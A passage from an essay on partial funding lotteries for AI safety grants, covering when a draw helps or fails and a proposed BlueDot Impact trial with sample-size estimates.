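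The funder may also worry about its own reputation. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, suspected that few agencies used lotteries because their staff and politicians found the idea unpalatable. In their *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"* (2016), Casadevall and Fang agreed that politics was a major barrier, because agencies don't like to admit that reviewers can't reliably rank proposals. A private funder doesn't have to persuade politicians, but a donor who is blamed for a bad grant won't want to explain that it was chosen by lottery. The funder should therefore enter only proposals that its staff would be willing to defend.

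Lotteries suit some grantees better than others. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* warns that large research groups may suffer most from gaps in funding. A student who loses a draw can apply again in four months, but an organisation with 30 employees may have to lay some of them off.

### Where a lottery could help in AI safety

None of the funders that Goldberg and colleagues name as users of partial lotteries specialises in AI safety. Their examples are mostly research agencies and large foundations, so a small AI safety fund could have tried a partial lottery without being listed. A donor lottery, by contrast, gives one person more discretion, because several donors pool their money and draw lots to choose which of them decides where all of it goes.

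A partial lottery would work best in an open call with many similar small proposals. In the $1 million round on Manifund's platform in 2026, for example, most of the projects that reviewers endorsed got nothing. The organisers could have funded the few strongest and drawn lots among the other endorsed projects.

A draw would not reduce the officer's influence over what the call asks for. If Ajeya Cotra had drawn lots among the replies to her 2023 call, Open Philanthropy might have funded different benchmarks, but all of them would still have been for AI agents. A draw also would not work in active grantmaking. When Jake Mendel encouraged Jason Gross to plan something larger than a $10,000 experiment, there was no pool of similar proposals to draw from.

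Proposals that could do harm don't belong in a draw either. If one officer thinks a project might reveal how to make models more dangerous, the funder should investigate her concern instead of giving the project a one-in-three chance. A lottery also can't make up for a lack of expertise. If staff can't tell good conceptual research from bad, a draw will pick just as many bad projects as they would.

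Coefficient Giving is short of staff time, so it could use a draw to decide which proposals to investigate. Officers would read the short expressions of interest, invite the best, decline the worst and draw lots for the remaining places in the queue. This would give unfamiliar applicants a better chance of a proper reading, and officers would still investigate every project before funding it.

### A trial that a funder could run

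BlueDot Impact, with its 1,250 or so mostly small grants in ten months, could run a trial quickly. It might proceed as follows:

1. Before opening the call, BlueDot tells applicants about the lottery and publishes the width of the band and the measures of success.
2. Two officers score each proposal separately, and either can exclude one that might do harm.
3. BlueDot funds the top 10%, rejects the bottom 60% and keeps the middle 30% for the draw.
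4. One officer privately marks the half of the middle band that she would rather fund.
5. BlueDot draws a third of the proposals from each half.
6. Two years later, outside researchers who don't know which projects she preferred judge the results.

The main measure would be the share of funded projects that the outside researchers consider valuable. Suppose they consider 50% of the officer's favourites valuable and 30% of the others. BlueDot would need about 91 projects in each group, or 182 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. Every 100 applications produce ten drawn grants, so it would need about 1,800 applications. At its 2026 pace it would receive that many in less than 15 months, even assuming that it funded every application it received.

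A smaller gap would be much harder to detect. If the shares were 40% and 30%, BlueDot would need about 700 drawn grants and 7,000 applications. The judges would also disagree with one another, which would make a real gap look smaller, so several should assess each project.

BlueDot should also follow the people who lost the draw. Only luck separates them from the winners, so comparing the two groups would show what the grants achieved. Casadevall and Fang pointed out this advantage of lotteries. BlueDot could usefully track whether people finished the project, still worked in AI safety two years later and found money elsewhere. With 182 winners and 364 losers, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points. If most of the losers did the same work with another funder's money, BlueDot's choices would have steered research less than its staff might think.

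Like the ARPA-E study, the trial would include too few hits to show whether the officer had a gift for finding them.

Such a trial would also provide little evidence about large grants. If Coefficient Giving's technical team settled a tenth of its grants by lottery, it would take about nine years at its 2025 pace to settle 182 that way. Several funders could reach that number sooner by running the same trial and pooling their results.
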